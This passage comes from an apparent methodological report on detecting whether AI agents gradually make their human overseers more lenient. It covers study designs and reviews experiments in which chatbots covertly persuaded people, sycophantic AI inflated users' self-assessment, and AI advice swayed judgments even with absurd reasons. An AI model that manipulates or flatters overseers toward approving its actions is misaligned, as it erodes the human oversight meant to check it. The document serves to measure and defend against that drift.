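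An organisation can prevent most spillover by having whole teams work with the AI and taking the comparison group from other teams. But teammates' judgments tend to change together, so they provide less information than those of the same number of unconnected people. If the panel consisted of teams of five whose members' changes correlated at 0.2, the standard error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.2} \approx 1.34$, to about 1.8 points. The interval around −3 would then include zero.

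News that reaches only one group can distort the comparison. If the overseers who work with the AI discuss an accident at a staff meeting, their risk ratings could rise by 2 points, hiding part of a fall that the AI caused. The organisation should send safety news to both groups at the same time and record the date. It can't control everything people hear, however, and a comparison group located far away to avoid spillover is also more likely to miss local news.

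Two comparison groups can help, one in the same building and one at another site. Similar changes in both would suggest that neither spillover nor local events had much effect. If only the nearby group's ratings fall, spillover and a local event are both possible explanations, and the log of events may help distinguish them.

#### Overseers who leave

*Attrition*, the loss of participants over time, biases the estimate when it depends on how people's judgments are changing. Suppose six of 30 exposed overseers become uneasy about the agent and leave. Had they stayed, their ratings would have risen by an average of 2 points, while the other 24 overseers' ratings fall by an average of 5.5. The average change across all 30 would have been −4 points, but only the −5.5 is observed. If the unexposed group's ratings fall by 1 point, the estimated induced shift is −4.5 points, when the true one is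 −3.

The best remedy is to keep collecting ratings from overseers who stop working with the AI, and to analyse them in their original group. If some stop rating altogether, the analyst can calculate how much their missing answers could matter. Suppose 3 of the 30 exposed overseers stop rating, and the other 27 lower their ratings by 4 points on average. If nobody's ratings could plausibly have changed by more than 20 points, the average change for all 30 lies between −5.6 and −1.6. Subtracting the comparison group's change of −1 gives an induced shift between −4.6 and −0.6, before allowing for chance.

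#### Different starting dates

Organisations often introduce an AI to one team at a time. The traditional way to analyse such a rollout is a *two-way fixed-effects* regression, which estimates a level for each person, a common effect for each period and a single effect of exposure to the AI. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* notes that this regression can be biased when the effect of exposure changes over time.

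Using people who already work with the AI as a comparison for those who start later can hide the AI's effect. Suppose every eight weeks of working with the AI lowers ratings by 2 points. An early team starts in week 13 and a late team in week 21. Between weeks 21 and 29, both teams' ratings fall by 2 points, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero for the late team, although the AI caused its entire fall.

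The remedy is to compare new users only with people who have not started yet. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* uses an imputation method that does this in two steps:

1. Estimate each person's level $\alpha_i$ and each period's common effect $\beta_t$ from unexposed observations only.
2. Use them to predict what each exposed observation would have been without the treatment, subtract the prediction from the recorded value, and average the differences.

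Different starting dates can also be useful. According to *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, they make some versions of the parallel-trends assumption partly testable. Callaway and Tsyawo (2023), in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends*, go further and use them to estimate effects when trends are not parallel. Their main model lets a common event affect people by different amounts:

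$$Y_{it}(0) = \alpha_i + \beta_t + \lambda_i F_t + \text{error} .$$

Here $F_t$ might be public alarm after an accident, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly overseer $i$ reacts to it. Data from people who have not yet started working with the AI help estimate these reactions. The method does not need many periods, but it does need variation in starting dates, which the example panel lacks.

### Designs that do not depend on who chose the AI

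Drawing lots is the most reliable way to decide who works with the AI. Any initial difference between the groups is then due to chance, which the standard error already allows for. Baseline ratings are still useful because they can be used to remove lasting differences between overseers. If personal averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing randomly assigned groups only in weeks 33–36 would give a standard error of about 2.7 points, twice that of difference-in-differences. Random assignment does not stop overseers from talking to each other or leaving, so the organisation still has to deal with spillover and attrition.

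Managers may refuse to keep a useful tool from half their staff permanently. A *delayed start* is easier to accept, because everyone gets the AI and only the starting date is chosen at random. Thirty of the panel's overseers could start in week 13 and the others in week 37, which leaves 24 weeks of comparison. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that when starting dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. Those weights may not be the ones an organisation wants, but with random dates it can instead compare those who have started with those still waiting, separately in each round. The comparison ends when the last group starts, so a delayed start cannot measure drift that takes two years to develop.

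Sometimes only one group works with the AI, such as a single safety board, and the organisation has no lots to draw. *Synthetic control* then builds a comparison from a weighted average of unexposed groups. The analyst chooses weights $w_k$, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so that the average follows the exposed board's ratings as closely as possible before exposure. The estimated effect afterwards is

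$$Y_{1t} - \sum_k w_k Y_{kt} .$$

Suppose the exposed board's averages in three baseline rounds are 50, 52 and 48. Board A's are 60, 62 and 58, and board B's are 40, 42 and 38. Weighting A and B equally reproduces the exposed board's averages exactly. If A later averages 57 and B 41, the synthetic board averages 49. If the exposed board then averages 45, its estimated shift is −4 points.

A close match over three rounds is weak evidence, though, because with many candidates and few rounds the analyst can find weights that fit the chance errors along with the real trend. Synthetic control therefore needs a long baseline. To judge the result, the analyst can treat each unexposed board as if it were the exposed one and repeat the calculation. With nine comparison boards, the real estimate can at best be the most extreme of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

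An organisation can also randomise which topics each overseer discusses with the AI. Suppose the vignettes cover four topics, such as deleting data and changing network access, with six vignettes each. Each exposed overseer discusses two randomly chosen topics with the AI and handles the other two without it. The analyst compares how much that overseer's ratings change on discussed and undiscussed topics. A bad mood, a piece of news or a new way of using the rating scale cancels out if it affects all topics equally. This design doesn't need an unexposed group. With 30 overseers, noise in the ratings gives the comparison a standard error of about 1.3 points, much the same as in the two-group design.

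The weakness of randomising topics is that general leniency cancels out too. If talking to the AI lowers ratings by 4 points on discussed topics and 3 points on the others, the comparison shows a drop of only 1 point. Randomising topics is a good way to test whether specific conversations change specific judgments, but randomly assigning people is better for measuring the total effect. An organisation that can do both should combine them.

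### How the mix of cases can change standards

Even a perfectly randomised comparison measures the combined effect of everything that comes with the AI. The AI may persuade overseers by explaining why its plans are safe, but it also determines which cases they see. Before the AI arrived, a third of the requests in an overseer's queue might have been dangerous. If the AI makes mostly harmless requests, dangerous ones become rare, and this alone could change what overseers regard as dangerous.

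*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments testing this effect. In the one closest to oversight, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for the first 96 and then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. A separate group had already rated how acceptable each proposal was.

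When unethical proposals became rare, students began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier, such as giving participants a plant described as a remedy for itching that would in fact cause it. Students who kept seeing the same mix of proposals did not change. In the statistical model, the relationship between a proposal's ethical rating and its rejection changed differently over time in the two groups. The interaction coefficient was 5.10 (95% interval 3.09 to 7.10), which is not a count of additional rejections. The paper's abstract describes the newly rejected requests as "innocuous", but in the detailed results the change was among the ambiguous proposals.

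In similar experiments with coloured dots, people widened their idea of "blue" as blue dots became rare, even when the researchers warned them, told them to be consistent and offered a bonus for consistency. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue. If the same holds for risk, an agent that makes mostly safe requests would make overseers stricter, and one that makes many dangerous requests would make them more lenient, even if neither agent argued for anything.

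### When the effect reverses or disappears

Feedback can reverse the direction of drift. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people blue and purple dots and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, the 51 people in the analysis called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier study. When they learned after every answer whether it was right, they called fewer dots blue. The same reversal occurred in a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, but people who did the feedback condition first did not widen their category in the condition without feedback.

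The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they say "blue" and suspect that they have become too strict. People with feedback see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less often. Overseers may hear about an approved action that caused damage, but they seldom learn that a refused action would have been safe. Neither laboratory condition matches this one-sided feedback, so the direction of the effect in real oversight is hard to predict.

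The widening also seems to be weaker in realistic tasks. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells as the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found only a weak, non-significant widening without feedback. In their literature review, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note that in several applied search tasks, withholding feedback removed the reluctance to report rare targets but did not reliably produce the opposite shift.

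Not all search tasks fit that pattern. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rarer, the 106 participants who received feedback missed more of them, while the 98 without feedback gave more false alarms. People may also differ. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a conference abstract by Ammalainen and Eppinger, reports that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect.

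In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor question whether the effect is a general feature of human judgment. They trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network then favoured the common category and correctly identified only 61% of the rare cases. This is weak evidence about people, because the network learned from correct labels, as a person given feedback would. Albrecht and Spektor also cite research in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. According to its title, however, one study they cite found that young men's judgments did shift with the prevalence of muscular bodies, though not of thin ones.

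A 2022 experiment by Levari, which Albrecht and Spektor describe, is more useful for oversight. It supports the theory that people judge a case partly by its position among the other cases they have seen. When rare cases also became more extreme, so that ambiguous ones kept their relative position, the effect shrank or vanished. The overseers in the example panel rate the same balanced set of vignettes every month, in a separate tool and before starting work, so this steady context might hide a change in standards that appears only while they work through the agent's queue. Adding test requests to the real queue would help detect such a change.

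### A group that sees the cases but not the AI

An organisation needs a third group to separate the effect of the case mix from the effect of the conversations. This group reviews the same cases as the exposed overseers without interacting with the AI. Each exposed overseer could have a partner in the group who receives copies of the agent's requests, rewritten as requests from human staff, with the agent's explanations and chat removed. Partners should also hear about the outcomes of approved actions as often as exposed overseers do, because feedback can reverse the effect of the case mix.

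Suppose lots decide who joins each group and the results are these:

| Group | Mix of cases | Interaction with the AI | Change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The agent's | Yes | −4 |
| Cases only | The agent's | No | −2 |
| Unexposed | Ordinary | No | −1 |

The difference between the cases-only and unexposed groups estimates the effect of the mix, which is −2 − (−1) = −1 point. The difference between the exposed and cases-only groups estimates the effect of interacting with the AI, which is −4 − (−2) = −2 points. These effects add up to the −3 points from the original comparison, but they could also have opposite signs. If a queue of mostly harmless requests raised ratings by 2 points while the agent's explanations lowered them by 5, the total would still be −3, and the two-group comparison would understate the effect of the explanations by 2 points.

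A fourth group could interact with the AI while reviewing the ordinary mix of cases, to test whether the AI's explanations have more influence when dangerous requests are rare. If they do, the effect of the explanations depends on the mix, and no single way of dividing the 3 points between the explanations and the mix applies to both queues.

These comparisons need more people than the example panel has. With the same noise and variation between overseers, detecting a 2-point effect of interaction with 80% probability would take about 110 overseers in each group. Detecting a 1-point effect of the mix would take about 440. Few organisations have that many overseers, so most would have to pool data with others or run a shorter experiment that changes the mix much more sharply.

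## Experiments that re-measured judgments after conversations with an AI

In several recent experiments, researchers asked people to judge a set of cases, let them talk to an AI, and then asked them to judge the same cases again. Most participants were lay people judging moral questions, so the results do not transfer directly to overseers who rate risks, but they give a first idea of how large an induced shift might be and how long it might last. Some of the experiments contain errors that an organisation could easily repeat.

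### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated eight short cases of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). They also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. After rating a case, each participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases a third time.

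For four of the cases, the researchers had told the chatbot to change the participant's mind without revealing this aim. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four cases, a neutral chatbot discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

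All 47 people who returned had discussed at least one case with a chatbot that argued for leniency. For 26 of them, the chatbot had also argued for strictness on another case. Their average ratings were:

| People | Chatbot's aim | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 | Leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| All 47 | Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| The 26 | Strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
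| The 26 | Leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| The 26 | Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and even strengthened over the two weeks, but the full sample does not support the claim that they strengthened. If we subtract the change in the neutral cases, as in difference-in-differences, the shift towards leniency is 0.47 points both straight after the conversations and two weeks later. Ratings of the leniency cases fell by another 0.17 points in between, but so did ratings of the neutral cases. Among the 26, the net shift towards leniency went from 0.39 to 0.49 points and the net shift towards strictness from 1.25 to 1.52. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two later rounds in either condition.

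The claim that the effect grew seems to come partly from an error in the effect sizes. Cohen's $d$ measures a difference in units of standard deviation. For paired measurements, one common version equals the $t$ statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. In the first comparison between the two chatbots, the paper reports $t(50) = 3.514$ for 51 people, which by this formula implies $d = 3.514/\sqrt{51} \approx 0.49$, but it reports $d$ as 0.181.

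The larger effect sizes, by contrast, are too high. For strictness after two weeks, the paper gives 2.269 in the results and 2.069 in the abstract. With 26 people, either value would imply a $t$ statistic above 10 and a p-value far smaller than the reported 0.008. The 2.269 is almost certainly the standard deviation of the changes. Dividing the average change of 1.48 points by it gives a $d$ of 0.65, which fits the p-value. The same correction gives 0.79 for strictness straight after the conversations. For leniency in the full sample, it gives 0.61 at first and 0.64 later. The corrected effects are still sizeable but show no clear growth, and the printed values rose because people's changes became more varied.

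The results for punishment were weaker. Straight after the conversations, an index of movement in the intended direction was higher for the persuasive chatbot than for the neutral one (0.127 against 0.028), but the difference disappeared two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not change significantly at either time. When it argued for strictness, they rose significantly only at the follow-up, from 3.23 to 4.25. So people who judged an act less harshly did not reliably recommend a lighter punishment, which is another reason to ask overseers for both a risk rating and a decision.

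Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but they do not report asking participants whether they had noticed. Also, a rating of how convincing a chatbot was means little after a chat about dogs and cats.

### Regression to the mean

The net shift of 0.47 points measures the effect of the chatbot's arguments only if, without them, the persuaded cases would have changed as much as the neutral ones did. The neutral cases are a poor comparison because the two sets started at different levels for a reason connected to rating errors.

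*Regression to the mean* is the tendency for unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. It caused the false fall of 0.9 points in the earlier example, where a manager gave the AI to the overseers with the highest ratings. If ratings have the same mean $\mu$ and spread on both occasions, correlate at $r$, and have a straight-line relationship, the expected second rating after a first rating of $y$ is

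$$E[Y_2 \mid Y_1 = y] = \mu + r\,(y - \mu).$$

The chatbot argued for leniency only when the first rating was high. If $\mu$ is 5.58, the first average for the neutral cases, and $r$ is 0.66, the correlation that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for moral dilemmas a week apart, then cases that started at 7.48 should fall to about 6.83 without any persuasion. The actual average after two weeks was 6.81. The right correlation for these cases could well be different, and at 0.8 regression to the mean would explain only about 0.38 of the 0.67-point fall. Regression explains less of the rise in the strictness cases. With $r = 0.66$, it predicts a rise of about 0.75 points, roughly half of the observed 1.48.

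The average for the neutral cases can't reveal this problem because it combines high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise, and the two changes largely cancel out.

Teng and colleagues tried to rule out regression to the mean by splitting the neutral cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below 5. Straight after the conversations, neither group had changed significantly, but the persuaded cases had. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. But people may have remembered their ratings from a few minutes earlier, which would have kept regression small at that point.

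The second part of the check compares the ratings straight after the conversations with those two weeks later. Neutral cases that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the leniency cases did not. This suggests that the effect of persuasion shrank, because the leniency cases had at first fallen further than similar neutral cases, and the neutral cases' later fall closed at least part of that gap. Teng and colleagues instead take the result to mean that persuasion lasted. The supplement does not compare the first and last ratings of persuaded and neutral cases with similar starting points, so it is unclear whether the shift towards leniency mostly lasted or largely disappeared.

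The study's overall *persuasion index* has the same weakness. The index is the change in a rating divided by the first rating. For persuaded cases, any movement in the chatbot's intended direction counts as positive, while for neutral cases a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative. If neither chatbot had any influence, and a rating of 7 returned to 6 while a rating of 3 returned to 4, the index would average 0.24 for persuaded cases and 0.10 for neutral ones. That gap of 0.14 is larger than the gaps of 0.107 and 0.128 that Teng and colleagues found.

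The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of further thought, because the neutral chatbot never discussed the case. The chatbot that argued nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Thinking about a case for five minutes might do the same, if people notice excuses for acts they had condemned and harms in acts they had excused. A better control would discuss the same case without taking a side.

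Organisations could make the same mistake with ordinary work records. Suppose an agent explains its plan only when an overseer rates the plan as very risky, and the overseer then lowers the rating. Part of that drop would probably have happened without the explanation. To measure the explanation's effect, the organisation could randomly choose which of the plans rated very risky the agent explains.

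### Choosing the direction by lot

An experiment by a different group avoids the regression problem by randomly assigning what the chatbot argued for. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 124 people who answered the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. Participants answered alone at first, then a week later after discussing each dilemma with one of two chatbots, and then alone again two weeks after that. One chatbot argued from *deontological* principles, which forbid certain acts whatever their benefits, and the other from *utilitarian* principles, which favour the act with the best overall consequences.

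In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces a better overall result, and in the other ten it does not. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives separate scores for deontological and utilitarian thinking. Any regression to the mean should affect both randomly assigned groups about equally, so it should not produce a difference between them.

On the day of the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological thinking and 0.98 in utilitarian thinking, each in the direction of the chatbot's principles. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, about 40% and 25% smaller. Lyu, Kim and colleagues call this slight decay. Their experiment is still the better evidence that a shift can last two weeks, because participants were randomly assigned and gave their last answers without the chatbot.

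The experiment has two main limitations. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not finish all three rounds, and some may have left because of how they reacted to their chatbot. It also had no group without an AI, so the difference between the groups cannot show how each would have changed without one.

A second experiment, with 274 people, had a comparison group who answered alone, but it had no follow-up. Immediately after the conversations, people who had used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking than the comparison group. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian thinking by 0.67 standard deviations.

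The participants then judged 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed, on subjects such as vaccination and surveillance. The increase in deontological thinking was statistically associated with a lower intention to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable indirect effect. This analysis cannot prove that the change in moral thinking caused the change in policy views, but it suggests that conversations about one set of cases may affect judgments of others. If so, randomising which topics overseers discuss with the AI would be a weaker test of drift, because their judgments on the undiscussed topics could shift too.

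### Influence without good arguments

An overseer might lower a risk rating because they found the AI's reasons convincing, or because they simply went along with its recommendation. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments that were run to distinguish the two, using everyday dilemmas such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for an agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300.

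In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by an AI, which half of them believed came from a philosopher. Participants trusted the supposed philosopher more than the AI, but the advice persuaded both groups equally. In the second, 490 people judged a dilemma, used an AI advisor, and judged the same dilemma again. Advice to act selfishly and advice to act generously moved their answers apart by about 24 points on a 100-point scale. It made no detectable difference whether the advisor had just given sensible answers or absurd ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to a person whose teammates weren't doing their share.

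In the third experiment, all 663 participants received a recommendation to act selfishly. It came with good reasons, with no reasons beyond a restatement of the dilemma, or with ridiculous reasons, including the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. Good reasons worked no better than none, and answers across these two groups moved about 8 points towards selfishness. Ridiculous reasons moved answers about 7 points away from selfishness. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also reports that advice influenced people whether or not it included an argument.

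Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough unless something in it is obviously wrong. If overseers do the same, an agent would not need good arguments to lower their risk ratings. But participants in these experiments gave their final answers right after reading the advice, so the results show influence on one answer, not drift.

People also defer on simple perceptual tasks. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. The experiment began with 150 trials without the AI, and participants' answers showed a small bias in the first block that then disappeared. This supports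 treating an overseer's first round as practice.

#### An AI that agrees

An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested the effects of *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them excessively. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people read an AI's response to an invented conflict, and the differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

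The researchers compared the groups only after the exchange, and neither experiment had a group without AI advice. Some of the difference could therefore come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments also had no follow-up.

A sycophantic agent, which agrees with whatever an overseer already thinks, could make lenient overseers more lenient and strict ones stricter. The group average might stay the same, so an analyst should also check whether the spread of the overseers' individual averages has grown.

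#### Help with writing

Overseers may use an AI to draft safety rules. Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied a similar situation in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). According to Teng and colleagues, biased assistants subtly shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. If drafting help has the same effect on overseers, warning them that the assistant may be biased would not be enough protection.

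### A result with no detectable effect

Advice from an AI does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The prize was real money, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. The final sample of 572 included the participants who acted as advisors.

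Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and none of the differences was significant. But the 95% interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

There may have been no clear effect because the model accommodated participants' views in conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. Nobody had told it to push donations up or down, whereas the chatbots in the two experiments with a two-week follow-up had instructions to argue for a position. An agent that asks for permission to act falls between these two cases. It may have no instruction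 to make overseers more lenient, but the reasons it gives will usually favour approval.

Participants in this study rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but their donations did not differ clearly. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as similarly convincing, but their judgments changed more after the persuasive one. Asking overseers how much the AI has influenced them is therefore a poor substitute for having them judge the vignettes again.

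### Size and duration

We can compare the sizes of these effects by converting them to a scale from 0 to 100. The comparison is only rough because the experiments asked different questions.

| Study | Comparison | Shift out of 100 | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Arguments for leniency and neutral chat | 6 | Straight after; uncertain at two weeks |
| Landes and colleagues | Before and after selfish advice, with good or no reasons | 8 | Same session |
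| Cheng and colleagues | Being in the right, after sycophantic and other AI | 17 | Same session |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to repair, after sycophantic and other AI | 8 | Same session |
| Maier and colleagues | Donations after AI advice and no advice | 5 (not significant) | Same session |

In the example panel, the comparison between exposed and unexposed overseers has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The panel would almost certainly detect an induced shift of 6 points, which is more than four times the standard error. If 40% of the shift faded before the next round, as the difference in deontological thinking did over two weeks, the panel would detect the remaining 3.6 points only about three times in four.

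The longest follow-up for a change in beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. Landes and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in these theories by 20% on average. The reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can refute, so this result may apply better to overseers who learn something true about an agent than to overseers who merely get used to it.

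Teng and colleagues suggest that an AI's influence may last longer than other people's, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuader, and a five-minute conversation differs from learning what others think. A fair test would have people and chatbots argue for the same position for the same length of time.

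Studies of longer AI use have mostly measured other things. Fang and colleagues' four-week randomised trial of chatbot use examined psychosocial effects, not judgments of fixed cases. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, a randomised trial due to end in December 2026, follows people for several months to measure how different kinds of AI use change the way they see and treat other people.

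### From lay participants to trained overseers

None of these experiments tested professional reviewers or asked for estimates of risk. Trained overseers might change less than the participants did, because they know more about the cases, may have to justify their decisions, and sometimes see what happens after an approval. Most participants had little reason to defend their first answer to a dilemma about a laptop or an unfair manager. Also, among the shifts that lasted at all, the largest immediate ones came from chatbots instructed to persuade.

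Other differences could make the effect on overseers larger. An overseer may read hundreds of an agent's explanations, and these will mostly favour approval. A shift that fades within weeks after one conversation could persist if the next conversation renews it. Overseers can also see the agent succeed repeatedly, which is stronger evidence than a chatbot can offer in five minutes, so their risk ratings may fall further and with more justification.

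The seven-month study of code reviewers described earlier observed experienced people who worked with AI agents over long periods, but the code they reviewed kept changing. The chatbot experiments kept the cases the same but lasted at most a few weeks. A study with a randomised delayed start and repeated vignettes would combine the strengths of both.

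## Relating the size of the change to the amount of AI use

If working with an AI makes overseers more lenient, those who work with it more should usually drift further. Researchers call this pattern a *dose-response relationship* and often treat it as evidence of cause and effect. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) cites Austin Bradford Hill, who argued in 1965 that the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked daily added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers had a higher death rate.

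Suppose the 30 exposed overseers in the example panel consist of 15 light users and 15 heavy users of the AI:

| Group | Hours with the AI per week | Change in ratings | Change minus that of the unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 unexposed | 0 | −1 | |
| 15 light users | 5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| 15 heavy users | 15 | −5.5 | −4.5 |

This pattern makes some other explanations less likely. If the exposed overseers' ratings had fallen only because all 30 heard a reassuring talk at a staff meeting, light and heavy users should have changed by about the same amount.

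But anything else associated with heavy use could produce the same gradient. Heavy users might be keener on AI, or work in teams whose requests have become safer. They also see more of the agent's cases and more of its explanations, so a gradient cannot separate the effect of the case mix from that of persuasion. The gradient could also be due to chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 5.3 points, as before, the 3-point difference between heavy and light users has a standard error of about 1.9 and a 95% interval from −6.8 to 0.8.

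### Measuring the dose

An organisation can measure AI use in several ways, and an overseer's own leniency can affect all of them:

| Measure | What it captures | How growing leniency could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Total time with the AI | Fewer hours if reviews get quicker, more if the overseer chooses to use the AI more |
| Messages | Exposure to the AI's arguments | Fewer, if the overseer asks fewer questions |
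| Decisions reviewed | Number of the AI's cases seen | More, if quick reviews leave time for others |
| Share of advice accepted | How often the overseer goes along with the AI | Higher |

The best measure of AI use is usually one that the organisation sets, rather than the overseer. For example, if the rota gives everyone ten hours a week with the agent, an overseer who takes six minutes per request will decide 100, and one who takes three minutes will decide 200. If the second overseer is quicker because they have stopped worrying, counting decisions would make their leniency look like the result of heavier AI use. If the organisation instead gives everyone 100 requests a week, the number of decisions is a safe measure, but hours would depend on how quickly each overseer works.

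The share of advice accepted is the worst measure of dose because it is partly an outcome. If new company guidance lowered an overseer's risk ratings, the overseer would accept more of the agent's proposals. An analyst who used acceptance as the dose would find that people who accepted more advice had become more lenient, even if the AI had influenced nobody. Counting the recommendations each overseer saw avoids this problem, and the organisation can study acceptance separately as a result of drift.

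#### Cumulative and recent use

The analyst also has to decide how much past use should count. If every hour with the AI has a permanent effect, the right dose is the total number of hours so far. If the effect fades, recent hours matter more. A simple formula covers both cases:

$$E_t = d_t + \rho E_{t-1},$$

where $d_t$ is the number of hours in week $t$, $E_t$ is the effective dose, and $\rho$ is the share of last week's effective dose that remains. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives cumulative use, and $\rho = 0$ gives use in the current week only.

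The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose one overseer uses the AI for 15 hours a week in weeks 13–20 and then stops, while another uses it for 5 hours a week in weeks 13–36, so that both total 120 hours. If 40% of the effect fades every two weeks, as the shift in deontological thinking did in the chatbot experiment described earlier, $\rho$ is about 0.77. By week 36, the first overseer's effective dose is about 1 hour and the second's is about 22.

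The example panel cannot show whether recent use or total use matters more, because everyone starts in the same week and each person's weekly hours stay constant, so heavy users have three times the dose of light users on either measure. Data from overseers who take long breaks from the AI would be more informative. If their ratings move back towards the baseline during the break, recent use probably matters more.

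### Thresholds, saturation and delays

The AI can have an effect without producing a steady gradient. One possible reason is *saturation*. If five hours a week is enough for overseers to become fully used to the agent, light and heavy users might both show an induced shift of −3 points, and the absence of a gradient would not be evidence against the AI as the cause. Another possible reason is a *threshold*. For example, there could be no effect below ten hours a week and a shift of −6 points above it. A straight line fitted to these results would wrongly suggest that five hours had some effect.

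An American hospital reform shows how different the total effect and the effect of a higher dose can be. In 1983 the public insurer Medicare stopped subsidising hospitals' labour costs, so hospitals with more Medicare patients received a larger dose of the reform. Callaway and colleagues estimate that the reform raised hospitals' use of capital relative to labour by about 18%, which is 50% more than the estimate from a standard regression. This ratio rose steeply with dose at low doses, but they estimate that at most doses a further increase slightly reduced it. The effect might have saturated, or hospitals with different doses might have responded differently to the same dose, which Callaway and colleagues consider possible.

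The example panel is poorly suited to finding such patterns because it has only two positive doses. The shifts of −1.5 and −4.5 points exactly fit a straight line with a slope of −0.3 points per hour, but they also fit many curves. An organisation that wants to know the shape of the relationship should include several levels of use, such as 2, 5, 10 and 15 hours, and compare each with the unexposed group before fitting a line.

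Effects can also take time to appear. *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Yu, 2026) reanalysed employment in American counties where companies began hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas. The dose was a score for how promising the local geology was. In the year fracturing began, employment growth hardly differed between these counties and others, or between counties with high and low scores. Both differences grew over the next four years. A study of overseers that ended after one month could likewise miss a link between the amount of AI use and the size of the change if that link appeared later.

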